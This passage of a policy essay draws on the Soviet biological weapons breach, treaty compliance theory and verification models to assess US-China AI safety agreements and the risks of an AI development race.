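In September 1992 Russia, Britain and the United States signed a joint statement in Moscow. Russia admitted the breach and promised access to the Defence Ministry's biological sites. In return, Russian experts could visit sites in the West, a concession that British officials had resisted.

Visits took place between 1992 and 1994, but Russian negotiators used the promise of equal treatment to keep visitors out of their military laboratories. They demanded agreed definitions and detailed rules before anyone could enter these sites, and they asked to see American military medical laboratories overseas. By 1994 the Defence Ministry was reversing whatever Russian diplomats conceded, and the process ended in 1996. In 2014 Leitenberg wrote that the three main Russian military laboratories were still closed to outsiders.

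Western money worked better than the joint statement. American and European programmes paid to convert Biopreparat and agricultural sites to civilian work, and the donors got to see what went on there. The site directors had a reason to let foreigners in because they needed the funds, whereas the military laboratories did not depend on Western aid.

### Did the treaty cause the expansion?

The dates make this unlikely. The programme was more than 40 years old when Soviet leaders expanded it, and they approved the expansion before they signed the convention. The scientists who proposed the expansion also had a motive unrelated to treaties. Soviet biology had suffered for decades because Stalin's government backed Trofim Lysenko, who rejected genetics. Carus describes biologists using the military's interest to get money for their ruined field.

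A stronger version of the argument blames Nixon's decision to end the American programme. Leitenberg's slides list this among the possible Soviet motives, because it offered a chance to get ahead alone. If that is right, unilateral American restraint encouraged the Soviet expansion, and the convention only came afterwards. But nobody has found a document that settles the question. The Federation of American Scientists' *The History of the Soviet Biological Weapons Program*, which summarises the 2012 book by Leitenberg and Raymond Zilinskas, reports that they could not establish why Moscow wanted the weapons or whom it meant to attack.

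The convention did help to hide the programme. Soviet diplomats could cite it indignantly in answer to every protest. From the late 1980s, the Soviet government also used the convention's yearly reports to claim, falsely, that its work was purely defensive. The convention probably increased the need for a civilian front too, because exposure after 1975 would have revealed a breach of international law. But Soviet weapons work was secret long before then, so the government would have concealed much of it anyway.

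Without the convention, however, the Soviet programme would have been legal. Britain and the United States could still have objected, but they could not have demanded that Moscow keep its word, and Yeltsin would have had no existing promise to return to.

Negotiations on a chemical weapons ban had more effect on Soviet behaviour than the Biological Weapons Convention did. Soviet leaders expected the ban to bring foreign inspectors, so in November 1986 the Politburo discussed destroying its biological stockpiles, which 11 years of membership in the convention had apparently not led it to do. The leaders set a timetable of about 18 months, but the military and Biopreparat obtained one extension after another, so destruction apparently began only in late 1989. Advanced research continued.

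### Did Soviet leaders think the Americans were cheating?

American intelligence had given Soviet leaders a reason to distrust Nixon's 1969 announcement that the United States was ending its offensive biological weapons programme. From about 1965, the FBI and the US Army fed Moscow false information about American chemical and biological research, hoping to mislead Soviet scientists. One channel was Dmitri Polyakov, a Soviet military intelligence officer who secretly worked for the United States. After Nixon's announcement, the false messages claimed that the offensive programme was continuing in secret. In *Polyakov's Run*, an account of the deception, the historian and former diplomat Raymond Garthoff (2000) asks whether American intelligence had been too clever.

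The CIA and Nixon's National Security Council learned of the false messages in early 1971, and the operation ended by the middle of that year. The Central Committee approved the expansion of the Soviet biological weapons program about six months later. Apart from this suggestive timing, little connects the two events. Leitenberg found no mention of the messages in Central Committee papers, and none of the officials and scientists he interviewed had heard of them. He concludes that they did not affect the decision.

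This may be slightly too confident. The papers he used date from 1986 to 1992, and officials writing then had little reason to mention a spy's report from 1970. His book with Zilinskas suggested more cautiously that the deception may have reinforced an existing Soviet belief that the Americans had never stopped, and the evidence seems to support no more than that.

Soviet officials told each other that the United States was cheating on the convention. Scientists at military institutes heard this as a reason to do their patriotic duty. In May 1990 Lev Zaikov, who oversaw the arms industry for the Politburo, repeated the claim in a memo to Gorbachev. But the KGB never showed Biopreparat's scientists any evidence, and Soviet intelligence never found a site for the supposed American work. Some people probably believed the claim, while others found it convenient.

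The lack of inspections protected the Soviet Union, which was breaking the treaty, but it also hurt the United States, which had no good way to prove that it was complying. The United States invited senior Soviet officials to see its converted facilities, but they were dismissive. Regular inspections would have let the Americans show year after year that they had stopped their weapons program, making it harder for people inside the Soviet system to keep claiming otherwise.

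### What did the United States lose?

Nixon had already given up the United States' biological weapons for his own reasons, and the convention added a legal promise not to build them again. That promise harmed the country only if the United States would otherwise have restarted its programme and doing so would have made Americans safer. Neither seems likely for a country with thousands of nuclear warheads.

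The Soviet weapons mostly endangered people outside the United States. Leitenberg found no evidence that the Soviet Union ever had a biological warhead for an intercontinental missile, and its aircraft could not reach the continental United States apart from Alaska. The likely targets were Western Europe and China. Nobody used the weapons in a war, and the best-documented victims were the Soviet citizens who died in Sverdlovsk.

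For most of the Soviet programme's existence, Western governments had no idea how large it was, so they could not plan their defences against it. A former head of the US National Intelligence Council called this the most significant American intelligence failure of the Cold War (Cross and Carus, 2025, *Is a biological weapons arms race on the horizon*).

American intelligence on biological weapons was thin even before the 1972 treaty, so this failure probably didn't happen because officials thought the treaty had solved the problem and stopped looking. During the Second World War, the Allies overestimated Germany's biological weapons and had almost no idea of the extent of Japan's. Biological weapons work is hard to detect from outside because it looks like ordinary medical research. American officials were also quick to suspect the worst about Sverdlovsk, despite the convention.

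Meselson's doubts may have come partly from lulling, since he had worked for the ban and had reason to hope that it was succeeding, but he also had scientific reasons. He saw gaps in the medical evidence, and an American professor who was living in Sverdlovsk at the time had noticed nothing unusual. The Reagan administration had meanwhile accused Soviet allies of spreading a toxin called "yellow rain" in Southeast Asia. Investigators, including Meselson, could not substantiate that charge, which made the accurate accusation about Sverdlovsk easier to dismiss.

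What happened after Pasechnik defected gives the cover view better support, because by then Western leaders did not have much doubt about the breach. Bush met Gorbachev at Malta in December 1989 and did not raise the matter. When Britain and the United States did protest, they told Moscow that they wanted to settle it quietly. They were afraid of weakening Gorbachev, whose help they needed on German reunification and large cuts in conventional and nuclear forces. This was probably a sensible choice, since those agreements removed far more military power than the biological programme contained. But two governments with strong evidence of a serious breach kept it from their own citizens to protect their relationship with Moscow. That relationship involved much more than the convention, so they might have stayed just as quiet if the convention had not existed.

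### Did the ban work on anyone else?

Most countries have never tried to build biological weapons. Cross and Carus count about two dozen organised programmes since 1900. The number running at once peaked at ten in the late 1970s, after the convention had taken effect, so the ban did not bring a quick decline. In April 2025 the US government listed Russia and North Korea as having offensive programmes and raised concerns about Iran and China. Even if all four had programmes, the total would be low by historical standards.

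Cross and Carus give most of the credit to the fact that biological weapons have seldom been of much use in war. Governments readily give up weapons they don't want, especially if doing so improves their diplomatic standing. On this account, the convention reflected a lack of interest in the weapons more than it caused one. The programmes in Rhodesia, South Africa and Iraq ended largely because their governments fell, which had little to do with the treaty.

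Other scholars argue that a moral taboo has held states back from biological weapons. Cross and Carus reject this as the main explanation, but their own evidence shows that governments care about the taboo. Nearly every state with a programme has hidden it, even though secrecy limits testing and training and keeps capable scientists away. The taboo probably made biological weapons less attractive to states that were already lukewarm about them, without stopping a large and determined one.

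### How much of this applies to AI?

The two cases are most alike in their technology. A data centre, like the equipment in a biological laboratory, can serve peaceful or hostile ends, and an observer who sees only the building learns little about its purpose. Neither the convention nor the September 2026 texts provide for inspectors. The West learned the full extent of the Soviet programme only when insiders defected, at least 14 years after the convention took effect.

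The Soviet government had to invent Biopreparat because no real company had a reason to employ 30,000 people on biological weapons. AI companies already exist and openly train very capable models, so a government could hide a forbidden project among a real firm's legitimate ones. But these firms also publish results and sell their models, which Biopreparat did not do with its weapons, so customers and rivals can see roughly how capable the models are.

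The larger difference is that the convention banned a whole class of weapons, while the SI Dialogue bans nothing. The Soviet Union broke the convention by having those weapons. Neither country can exploit the dialogue by secretly building what the other has given up, because the dialogue doesn't require either to give anything up. A government could still do harm by lying in the talks or hiding an accident, but its rival would not have disarmed in the meantime. The Soviet breach is therefore a better warning about a future AI limit that lacks inspections than about the present dialogue.

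The Soviet breach is a serious warning for any cap on AI development. The Soviet Union broke its promise for a weapon with no commercial value and no clear military purpose. Advanced AI is very valuable to both businesses and armies, so the temptation to cheat would be much greater. Cheating would probably do more damage too. The United States had nuclear weapons to fall back on during the many years it was deceived about biological weapons, but a country that slowed its AI development while its rival secretly continued might have no comparable protection.

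The silence of 1989 and 1990 is the part of the Soviet case most relevant to talks that set no limits. If American officials learned in the week before a summit that a Chinese model had caused serious damage abroad and that Beijing had concealed it, they would have the same reasons to raise it quietly that Bush had at Malta. Chinese officials would have similar reasons if an American company were at fault.

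## Would a limited AI agreement invite cheating?

Large secret programmes like the Soviet one are rare. Governments keep most of the agreements they sign, usually without the threat of punishment. If that held for AI, the United States and China could worry less about cheating and sign more agreements. But governments tend to sign agreements that they will find easy to keep.

### Easy music

In *Is the Good News about Compliance Good News for Cooperation?*, Downs, Rocke and Barsoom (1996) imagine a school board member who wants to know whether cutting rehearsals has harmed her district's orchestras. She counts the mistakes at fifteen concerts in her district and fifteen in a district that made no cuts. The numbers are about equal, so she decides that rehearsals are useless, without noticing that her own orchestras have switched to easier pieces.

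Treaty compliance can be misleading in the same way. Downs and colleagues call an agreement *deep* if it makes states act very differently than they would have without it. Few states have a reason to break a shallow agreement, so even perfect compliance with one is little evidence of how they would behave under a deep one. SALT II, for example, would have let the number of nuclear weapons grow by 50–70%. The Montreal Protocol may also have been shallower than it looks, because some economists thought it mostly formalized cuts that polluters were already prepared to make.

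In their model of a tariff treaty, deeper cuts require stronger enforcement. Two countries start with tariffs of 100%. If they agree to cut them by 5%, the threat of two rounds of retaliation is enough to prevent cheating. With larger cuts, the temptation to cheat grows faster than the benefit of the treaty, and even permanent retaliation can't sustain a cut of more than about 37%. Real trade agreements fit this pattern. When governments lowered trade barriers further in the 1990s, they also made it much harder for a country that broke the rules to block its own punishment.

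Retaliation deters cheating only if the cheater still has something to lose later. A state that expected to gain a lasting lead in AI by breaking a limit might not care what its rival did afterwards.

One advantage of narrow agreements is that they can last. Godek and Elmgren, in *Establishing a U.S.-China AI Risk and Incident Dialogue*, argue from earlier US-China arrangements that talks survive when they are regular, narrow in scope and useful to both sides. This is sensible advice for keeping a dialogue alive, but it is also likely to produce commitments that demand little of either side.

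### Honest mistakes

Downs and colleagues were criticising the managerial school, a group of scholars who think governments seldom break treaties on purpose. In *On Compliance*, Chayes and Chayes (1993) blame most apparent breaches on unclear wording, on governments that lack the means to do what they promised, and on the time that large changes take. They add that officials follow treaties routinely, and that anyone who proposes breaking one has to win over colleagues. On this view, better wording, technical help and regular consultation do more good than threats.

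Chayes and Chayes admit that nobody can prove that states generally tend to comply, and they treat this as a useful assumption. They mention a survey of two centuries of American foreign policy that found only forty interesting cases in which the country seriously considered whether to keep an inconvenient commitment. Downs and colleagues could reply that governments avoid making inconvenient commitments.

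The early work of the US-Soviet missile commission fits the managerial view well, since most disputes ended once one side explained an odd-looking silo or both agreed on a definition. That view poorly explains what happened under the naval limits that the great powers accepted in Washington in 1922. The United States built two aircraft carriers of nearly 36,000 tons under a limit of 33,000, and a Japanese cruiser was 20% heavier than Japan had announced. Downs and colleagues cite historical research that found Japan's breaches were systematic and often secret.

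Both schools are probably right, but about different agreements. Most breaches of a treaty that requires little will be mistakes, but more of them will be deliberate when a treaty requires a lot. Confusion is a more likely problem than cheating for the US-China incident channel, because nobody has defined what counts as an incident. A cap on training would give both countries a strong reason to cheat.

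An agreement can also fail even when every member complies with it. Chayes and Chayes note that members of the international whaling convention kept within their quotas, but the quotas were so high that the whale population crashed.

### Seeing enough without seeing too much

*Why Arms Control Is So Rare* (Coe and Vaynman, 2019) argues that states sign so few serious limits on weapons because inspections can reveal too much. A state suspected of secret cheating can always prove its good conduct by letting its rival look, but an inspector who confirms that a base holds no banned missiles may also learn how best to attack it.

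In their model, an agreement has to meet two requirements. The first is that cheating must not pay. If we ignore the discount for delay, this means

(*a* + (1 − *a*)*t*)*V* ≥ *aG* − *c*.

Here *a* is the chance that a secret programme succeeds in a given period, and *t* is the chance that the rival detects a programme that has not yet succeeded. *V* is the most the agreement can offer a state for complying, *G* is the gain from a successful programme, and *c* is the programme's cost. The left side is the expected loss from cheating, and the right side is the expected gain.

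Some invented numbers show how much *G* matters. If *a* is 0.1, *V* is 10 and *c* is 1, a gain of 100 requires a detection chance of at least 89%. A gain of 50 requires only 33%, and with a gain of 15 the agreement holds without any monitoring.

Monitoring must also not reveal so much that the watching state would rather exploit what it learned than keep the agreement. If deterring cheating requires more access than the inspected state can safely allow, the two states cannot make a deal, even though both would be better off with one.

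Coe and Vaynman find this problem in several arms races. Iraq had suspended its nuclear, chemical and biological weapons programmes by 1996, but it kept obstructing inspectors because it thought the United States would use what they saw to help overthrow Saddam Hussein. The inspections therefore never reassured anyone, which contributed to the war of 2003. Between the world wars, Britain resisted inspections that would have exposed its military weaknesses. The most successful limits of that period covered large warships, which governments could monitor by spying.

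That last example is less clear-cut than it sounds, because the United States missed most of Japan's naval cheating. Spies could presumably count battleships more easily than they could work out how much cruisers weighed.

The severity of the problem depends partly on the technology. Vaynman and Tristan Volpe, whose work Daley draws on, ask whether an observer can tell its military uses from its civilian ones and how widely armies and industries use it. A missile silo is easy to identify. A fermenter may produce beer, vaccines or biological agents, and the factory around it may contain unrelated trade secrets. Nuclear plants are also hard to judge from outside, but they are separate from the rest of the economy, so many governments have let inspectors into them.

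Vaynman and Volpe studied 24 technologies. States almost never agreed to limit those that were widespread and had military uses that were hard to tell apart from civilian ones, such as drones and cyber weapons. They expect AI to belong to this group. They suggest that governments regulate how states use such technologies instead of what they possess, and accept that a breach may be discovered only after the damage is done.

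### Daley's feedback loop

Daley is somewhat more hopeful, because the large data centres that train AI models need thousands of chips and a great deal of power, which makes them fairly visible. But he argues that the usual problems of verification make each other worse in AI. His test case is the agreement to declare large training runs in advance. Companies would have to keep records that are hard to alter, and a joint technical office would compare them with chip inventories and ask for a visit if something looked wrong. He expects trouble to develop in this order:

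1. To check a run, the office needs to know how many chips a data centre has, how busy they are and something about the work they are doing. The same facts show how quickly the country could mobilise its computing power and which sites do national security work.
2. AI makes the records more revealing. A rival could combine plain totals with satellite images and hiring data to work out a laboratory's schedule, and could store the records for better systems to analyse later.
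3. The inspected state expects this and hands over less.
4. With less data, there is more doubt about compliance. Opponents of the agreement use that doubt to demand stronger proof.
5. Stronger proof requires more access, which revives the fear of spying.

In Coe and Vaynman's terms, the minimum access rises while the maximum falls. A better monitoring system could therefore leave less room for an agreement. The threshold would also go out of date, because developers keep finding ways to get more capability from the same amount of computing.

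No state has yet monitored another's training runs, so nobody has observed this loop. The loop depends on monitoring leaking more secrets as it gets better at detecting breaches. Daley wants systems that reveal only whether a state is complying, and that let the inspected state check what the monitors collected and kept. If engineers could build them, better technology would make agreements easier. So far, researchers have measured and reduced leaks in six limited verification tasks, which falls far short of showing that a system could keep secrets from a foreign intelligence service. Daley expects such measures to slow the loop but not stop it.

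### Four narrow agreements

The agreements that the United States and China have discussed or might soon discuss vary widely in how much an honest party would risk.

| Agreement | A breach would be | Who could see it | What the cheat gains | What the honest party loses |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Incident notification | staying silent about a serious incident | victims, if the damage crosses a border; otherwise the developer and its government | less blame, and a hidden weakness | a warning it had counted on |
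| Ban on AI help with biological weapons | using AI in a weapons programme, or allowing the release of models that help with one | outside testers, for released models; almost nobody, for a secret programme | a weapon of doubtful use | some legitimate research |
| Human control of major military action | letting AI launch a major operation | probably only the attacking force | speed | possibly the first days of a war |
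| Shared safety testing | hiding bad results, or using shared methods to build stronger models | anyone, for released models; the developer, for unreleased ones | a rival's methods and weaknesses | knowledge it cannot take back |

*Incident notification.* Suppose the governments also promised to use the incident channel. *A U.S.-China Communication Channel on AI Incidents* gives examples of incidents it might cover, including the theft of a leading model and a compromised AI system that attacks infrastructure in several countries. The victims would notice an attack but might not know whose system was responsible. A theft would be easier to hide, and a government might want to, because a warning would alert the rival to a stolen copy it could look for.

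It would often be hard to tell whether a state that stayed silent was cheating. *Despite trust deficit, US and China explore alert system for AI safety* (Lim and Kok, 2026) reports that the proposal the two sides discussed in New York covered incidents that threatened national security. Each government would presumably decide for itself which incidents qualified. A state that reported honestly while its rival stayed silent would suffer some embarrassment and reveal a little about its own failures, but it would be no worse defended than before as long as it kept up its own monitoring.

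If an agreement banned AI help with biological weapons, outsiders could test whether a released model gives dangerous help, but they could learn much less about a government laboratory. In the Nuclear Threat Initiative's *Trump-Xi Summit*, Nathan Paxton writes that the use of a biological tool reveals almost nothing about the user's intent. Even a developer has trouble judging its own users. In September 2026 Anthropic published its first documented cases of misuse that could support weapons development. Its safeguards had not blocked all of the misuse, partly because the same research can have a peaceful purpose.

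Paxton doubts that a state that cheated would gain much, because biological weapons are slow and unpredictable, and Lewis thinks AI does not change that. Soviet leaders wanted such weapons anyway, but a state that kept to the agreement would still lose little militarily, since the 1972 convention already forbids them. False accusations may be a bigger danger than cheating. Lewis recalls that the United States bombed a pharmaceutical factory in Sudan in 1998 after satellite images and soil samples seemed to show that it was making weapons.

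Udinmwen (2026) points out in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* that neither government has explained how the Shenzhen understanding on human control of major military action will work. From outside, a strike started by an AI system would look the same as one ordered by an officer.

How much this matters depends on which of Bessent's three versions the leaders meant. Neither government is likely to want a machine starting a major operation, least of all the Chinese Communist Party, which guards its control of the army closely, so a rule limited to such operations would require almost no sacrifice. A rule covering every military decision would slow both forces, for example in shooting down incoming missiles. A state that obeyed could begin a war at a disadvantage and might discover only then that its rival had cheated.

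Shared safety testing can hurt the honest party immediately, because its rival could use the shared methods to strengthen its own models. Bucknall and colleagues saw this danger in joint evaluations. *Renewed US-China AI dialogue serves US security interests* (Chow, 2026) reports that former American officials have recommended safety talks partly because the talks would give Washington insight into China's advances and vulnerabilities. That argument may help win support in Washington, but it gives Chinese officials who read it a reason to share less.

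### Limits that only the rival would feel

A state can also exploit an agreement without breaking it. Lewis's complaint about Chinese thresholds in conventional arms talks is an example, and he sees a precedent in Soviet behaviour. The United States did much the same during the Cold War when, according to research cited by Coe and Vaynman, it favoured limits on the kinds of weapons in which the Soviet Union was ahead.

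An American proposal to restrict AI models that anyone can download would fall mainly on Chinese companies, while a Chinese proposal to cap the largest training runs would fall mainly on American ones. Both could be sensible safety measures, so a one-sided effect doesn't prove bad faith. But if a proposal wouldn't require the country making it to stop doing anything, it is a request for the rival to slow down, and that country should probably offer something in return.

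### Which agreements are safe without trust?

A state can safely sign an agreement with a rival it distrusts if the rival's cheating would leave it no worse off than having no agreement. Incident notification, a comparison of testing procedures that both sides would be willing to publish, and a promise to keep humans in charge of major operations all meet this condition. A ban on AI help with biological weapons also does, even though nobody could fully verify it, because honest states have already given up those weapons.

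A rule that humans must take part in every military decision fails the test, as does joint testing of unreleased models. A cap on training fails it most clearly, since the honest party would fall behind while its rival kept training. These agreements need quick verification. Daley notes that if monitors discover a forbidden run only after the developer has trained and copied the model, the discovery is informative but comes too late to serve as a warning.

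Someone also has to act on what the monitors find. NIPP (2026), an American research institute that is sceptical of arms control, argues that the United States is usually reluctant to confront cheats and goes on honouring agreements long after its opponents have stopped. The record is more mixed. In 1988 the United States refused to conclude new nuclear agreements until the Soviets dismantled the Krasnoyarsk radar, but in 1990 it protested only quietly about Soviet biological weapons. Before signing a cap on AI, a government should decide what it would do if it caught the other side cheating, because inspections won't protect it much if it would probably say nothing.

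## Can safety dialogue make the race faster?

Safety cooperation could do harm even if both countries keep every promise. Officials may watch a danger less closely because talks make it seem handled (*lulling*). Developers may take more risks because AI is safer, or only seems safer (*risk compensation*). A government may offer visible but weak talks in place of the stricter rules people were demanding (*displacement*). Critics of AI diplomacy often treat these effects as one, but each needs its own evidence.

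### Did arms control make Americans relax?

During the Cold War, critics of arms control argued that treaties would lull the United States into neglecting its defences while the Soviet Union kept building. The political scientist Sean Lynn-Jones examined this claim for Carnesale and Haass's *Superpower Arms Control* (1987), a history commissioned by the US Arms Control and Disarmament Agency. He also considered the opposite, a *stimulating effect*, in which an agreement leads a country to arm more. According to the review in *Foreign Affairs*, the book's evidence did not suggest that agreements had lulled the United States into spending less, but "quite the contrary".

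An agreement could stimulate spending because a president needs the armed forces and Congress to support a treaty, and they can ask for new weapons in return. Kennedy's promise to keep testing underground was one such concession. Scoville (1977) complained that the politics of winning support had forced Kennedy to make the promise, and that the best anyone could say of the 1963 test ban was that it protected the environment. The submarine and bomber that Laird demanded in 1972 were another concession. According to a commentary republished by the National Institute for Public Policy (2022), the Joint Chiefs of Staff joined him in that demand. They also wanted a vigorous research programme, better versions of the weapons that SALT I still permitted, and preparations in case the agreements collapsed.

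Trachtenberg (2021), in *Overselling and Underperforming*, comes closer to the lulling charge. He argues that the United States cut its arsenal under various treaties but often failed to modernise what was left, while Moscow kept deploying more sophisticated weapons. His account fits the 1990s and 2000s better than the 1970s, but after the Soviet Union collapsed, Congress would probably have lost interest in new warheads even without a treaty. American military spending did fall during détente, from about 9% of national output in 1968 to about 5% a decade later, but the withdrawal from Vietnam explains much of that.

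The Cold War critics feared that their country would compete less hard. Supporters of restraint would welcome that effect if AI talks had it on both governments. They have more reason to worry that talks will stimulate competition, since a president might win security officials' support for a modest AI limit by promising them more computing power or looser rules. There is no sign of such a bargain behind the SI Dialogue, which sets no limits and so left nobody with a loss to be compensated for.

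The lulling that would matter for AI is a loss of vigilance about the technology itself, with fewer people looking for faults or preparing for accidents. Military budgets are a poor measure of that. Nobody seems to have measured whether the US-China talks have had this effect, and the September announcements are only ten weeks old.

### How fast would a state choose to go?

A simple formula shows why it matters what a dialogue changes. The numbers are invented. Suppose a state chooses its speed of AI development, *x*, to make this as large as possible:

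*b* ln *x* − *D* · *h* · *x*.

Here *b* is the value of speed, which is higher when a rival seems threatening. *D* is the loss from a disaster, and *h* is the chance of disaster that each unit of speed adds, so the total risk is *hx*. The natural logarithm, ln, gives speed diminishing returns. The state speeds up until the benefit of going slightly faster, *b*/*x*, equals the expected cost, *Dh*. It therefore chooses

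*x* = *b*/(*Dh*).

| What the dialogue changes | Speed chosen | True risk of disaster |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Nothing (*b* = 1, *D* = 10, *h* = 0.05) | 2 | 10% |
| Better safety methods halve *h* | 4 | 10% |
| The state wrongly believes that *h* has halved | 4 | 20% |
| The rival seems less threatening, so *b* halves | 1 | 5% |

When AI really becomes safer, the state speeds up enough to cancel the whole improvement (complete risk compensation). If dialogue only lulls it into believing AI is safer, the state speeds up just as much without the protection, and the risk doubles. But if dialogue leaves officials less afraid of their rival, the state slows down and the risk halves.

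The exact cancellation in the second row depends on the logarithm, under which doubling the speed halves the value of going slightly faster. Suppose doubling the speed cut that value to a quarter instead. Starting from the same speed and risk, halving *h* would then raise speed only to about 2.8, and the risk would fall to 7%. If doubling the speed cut the value only to about 71%, speed would rise to 8 and the risk to 20%. So we can't tell from the formula whether real safety improvements will lower the risk. The last two rows depend less on the choice of curve. On all three curves, a false belief in safety raises the true risk and a less threatening rival lowers it, although the amounts differ.

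A chip shortage could also stop safety improvements from making the race faster. If the state wanted to go faster than 2 but lacked the chips, halving *h* would cut the risk to 5% without changing the state's speed.

### When safer technology makes a race more dangerous

The formula leaves out the rival's response. *Safety Not Guaranteed* (Stafford, Trager and Dafoe, 2022) models two states that gradually learn how to use a new technology, such as an AI weapon. At any time a state can wait, deploy a weaker version that it understands well, or deploy the most powerful version it can build. The most powerful version offers a better chance of winning but carries a higher risk of a disaster that would hurt both states. Each state would rather lose than suffer the disaster. A state's *enmity* towards the other is how much it minds losing, on a scale where the disaster counts as 1.

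In one of their examples, enmity is 0.3 and one state is ahead. If deploying the most powerful version carries a disaster risk above about 20%, both states wait, and if they draw level they use only the weaker version. If the risk is below about 17%, both always deploy the most powerful version they have. A safety advance that cut the risk from 21% to 16% would therefore make each deployment safer but the race more dangerous, because both states would start always deploying their most powerful version.

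Further advances do help, because by then the states are already taking every risk they can. For the same reason, safety research is more likely to reduce the danger between bitter enemies than between moderate ones. Stafford and colleagues conclude that scientists should sometimes wait to share safety research until it is good enough to reduce the risk substantially. They don't think sharing is generally harmful, and they studied only the least dangerous of their model's stable outcomes, in which lower enmity never raised the risk.

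*The IAEA Solution* (Stafford and Trager, 2022) describes a safer way to share knowledge. The leading state shares some technical discoveries, and in exchange the laggard agrees not to pursue one kind of technology. The deal needs no outside enforcer. But when the prize for being ahead is large, it works only if the gap between the two states falls within a certain range.

Two models from autumn 2026 deal with AI companies. In *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, Gan (2026) imagines three companies in a period when AI speeds up AI research. In the main scenario, racing at full speed carries a 75% chance of catastrophe. Gan took that figure from a worked example by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, and offers the scenario as an illustration, not a forecast.

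If safety research became 25% more productive and the companies carried on as before, the chance of catastrophe would fall to 63%. But the companies would raise the share of computing power they devote to making AI more capable from 50% to 61%, so the chance would fall only to 66%. For productivity improvements of 25% to 100%, this risk compensation would cancel between 26% and 34% of the safety gain, leaving most of the benefit.

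When safety research was a quarter *less* productive, the companies in Gan's model raced even harder. Removing the prize for coming first did slow them, and it cut the chance of catastrophe to about 12%. Rivalry also matters in *The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026), which finds that dividing the same resources among more firms shifts effort from safety to speed, and that in a large enough market firms race even though they expect success to leave them worse off.

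*Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) helps explain why safety work could encourage either racing or restraint. In its model, two firms risk disaster when the more advanced one gets ahead of what safety research can handle. If being ahead of safety research carries little danger, the only stable result is that both firms race at full speed. If it is very dangerous, endless racing is no longer stable and the firms hold back. Between these extremes, either can happen.

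A measure that makes it less dangerous to run ahead, such as better containment of a misbehaving model, could encourage racing. But Fudenberg and Koh also find that faster safety research favours restraint, because a firm that pauses has less time to wait before safety catches up. They wrote about companies but think their results might also apply to the United States and China. If so, the two governments should be more willing to share research that helps people understand advanced models than tools that only limit the damage when something goes wrong.

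Sheehan proposes a rule of thumb for deciding what to share. If a technique made a model "25 percent safer and 2 percent more capable", he would want even adversaries to adopt it. This rule includes the capability that the technique itself adds, but not how developers react once their models are safer. With the logarithm above, a state would respond to a 25% cut in *h* by going a third faster, and the risk would not change. In Gan's scenario, about three-quarters of the benefit of a 25% improvement in safety research would remain.

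Gan's result seems closer to the present situation, because leading developers already appear to go about as fast as their chips, electricity and money allow. Better safety methods can't speed up training that is limited by a shortage of chips, but they could still affect decisions about release. A government that holds a model back for testing would probably allow its release sooner if the tests improved. That would also be risk compensation, but allowing earlier release is a large part of the reason for having good tests.

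### Does silence make each side assume the worst?

Sheehan argues for dialogue partly on the grounds that leaders who know nothing about a rival's precautions will "assume the worst". In the formula, their ignorance would keep *b* high, and good news about those precautions would lower it.

The same conversation might also lower the *perceived* danger, *h*. Officials could come home thinking that both countries have the problem under control. If nothing has become safer, the true risk falls only when *b* drops by a larger proportion than perceived *h*. For example, if *b* fell by 20% and perceived *h* by 10%, the risk would fall from 10% to 8.9%. If the percentages were swapped, it would rise to 11.3%.

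American history supports the first half of Sheehan's claim better than the second. In the late 1950s American officials could see little of the Soviet missile programme, and some forecasts put the Soviet arsenal at hundreds of long-range missiles within a few years. Satellite photographs in 1961 showed only a handful, but the United States still deployed 1,000 Minuteman missiles. Officials had been more afraid because they knew so little, but by the time they had better information, the build-up had supporters with other reasons to want it.

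*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013), the best-known model of an AI race, also gives reasons for doubt. In the model, each of *n* teams chooses a level of safety, *s*, between 0 and 1, and has a capability drawn at random between 0 and *μ*. The team with the highest capability minus safety builds the first powerful AI, and its *s* is the chance that this AI doesn't cause a disaster. Enmity, *e*, runs from 0, when a team doesn't care who wins, to 1, when a rival's success seems as bad as a disaster.

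If no team knows anyone's capability, including its own, each chooses

*s* = *μ*/(*en*),

or complete safety if this comes to more than 1. More teams and more enmity therefore make the race more dangerous, while a larger *μ* makes it safer, because cutting corners then gives less of an advantage. Armstrong and colleagues also worked out what happens when teams know more. For two teams, their formulas give these chances of disaster:

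| What each team knows | *e* = 1, *μ* = 1 | *e* = 0.5, *μ* = 1 | *e* = 1, *μ* = 2 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Nobody's capability | 50% | 0% | 0% |
| Only its own | 67% | 56% | 33% |
| Both teams' | 67% | 42% | 42% |

Complete ignorance is safest, but real developers know at least something about their own models, so the useful comparison is between the last two rows. Learning about the rival makes no difference in the first column, reduces the danger in the second and increases it in the third. A team that learns it is far ahead can take more precautions, while one that learns a rival is close behind cuts them. Less enmity reduces the danger whatever the teams know.

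Sheehan wants governments to exchange information about precautions, not capabilities, but it is hard to share one without revealing the other. If Chinese officials explained how they test whether a model can design a pathogen, the Americans might infer that some Chinese models are close to being able to do so.

Fudenberg and Koh view openness more favourably. In their model, firms find it harder to hold back when each can hide its newest capabilities for a while, because a firm that cheats can then build a larger lead before its rival reacts. Their results differ from Armstrong's partly because Armstrong's teams choose their safety level once, whereas Fudenberg and Koh's firms keep watching and responding to each other. Governments also watch and respond, which makes the newer model more realistic in this respect. But openness helps in that model by protecting restraint, and the United States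 and China have not yet agreed to any restraint.

In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, Fernández Domingos and Han (2026) tested how people behave in such a race by pairing 338 participants, recruited online, as rival companies. In each round, a player could develop safely and move forward one step, or unsafely and move one and a half. The unsafe choice also had a higher immediate payoff, but it raised the player's own chance of losing everything after winning or tying. That chance could reach 10%, 60% or 90%, depending on the group.

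Fernández Domingos and Han expected players to be more cautious at 90% risk than at 60%, but found no significant difference. People may not adjust their behaviour to risk as closely as the formulas assume, which weakens the case for strong risk compensation. Players were more likely to choose the unsafe option just after their rival had, and they tended to take more risks when they fell behind.

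These patterns are only suggestive. Fernández Domingos and Han looked for them after their planned comparisons had found nothing, and they warn that one round's choice may not have caused the next. Each player's risk also affected only that player, whereas an AI disaster could hurt both countries. The experiment didn't test silence either, because everyone could see what their rival had done.

Still, the results fit the idea that people in a race respond to what their rival does. Sheehan's dialogue should therefore slow the race if each government finds the other more careful than it had feared, but it could make a government hurry if that government finds its fears were justified. Half of China's leading developers publish no safety results, so the dialogue might not reassure the Americans, and Chinese officials might be equally unimpressed by American companies.

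### Do weak talks take the place of stronger rules?

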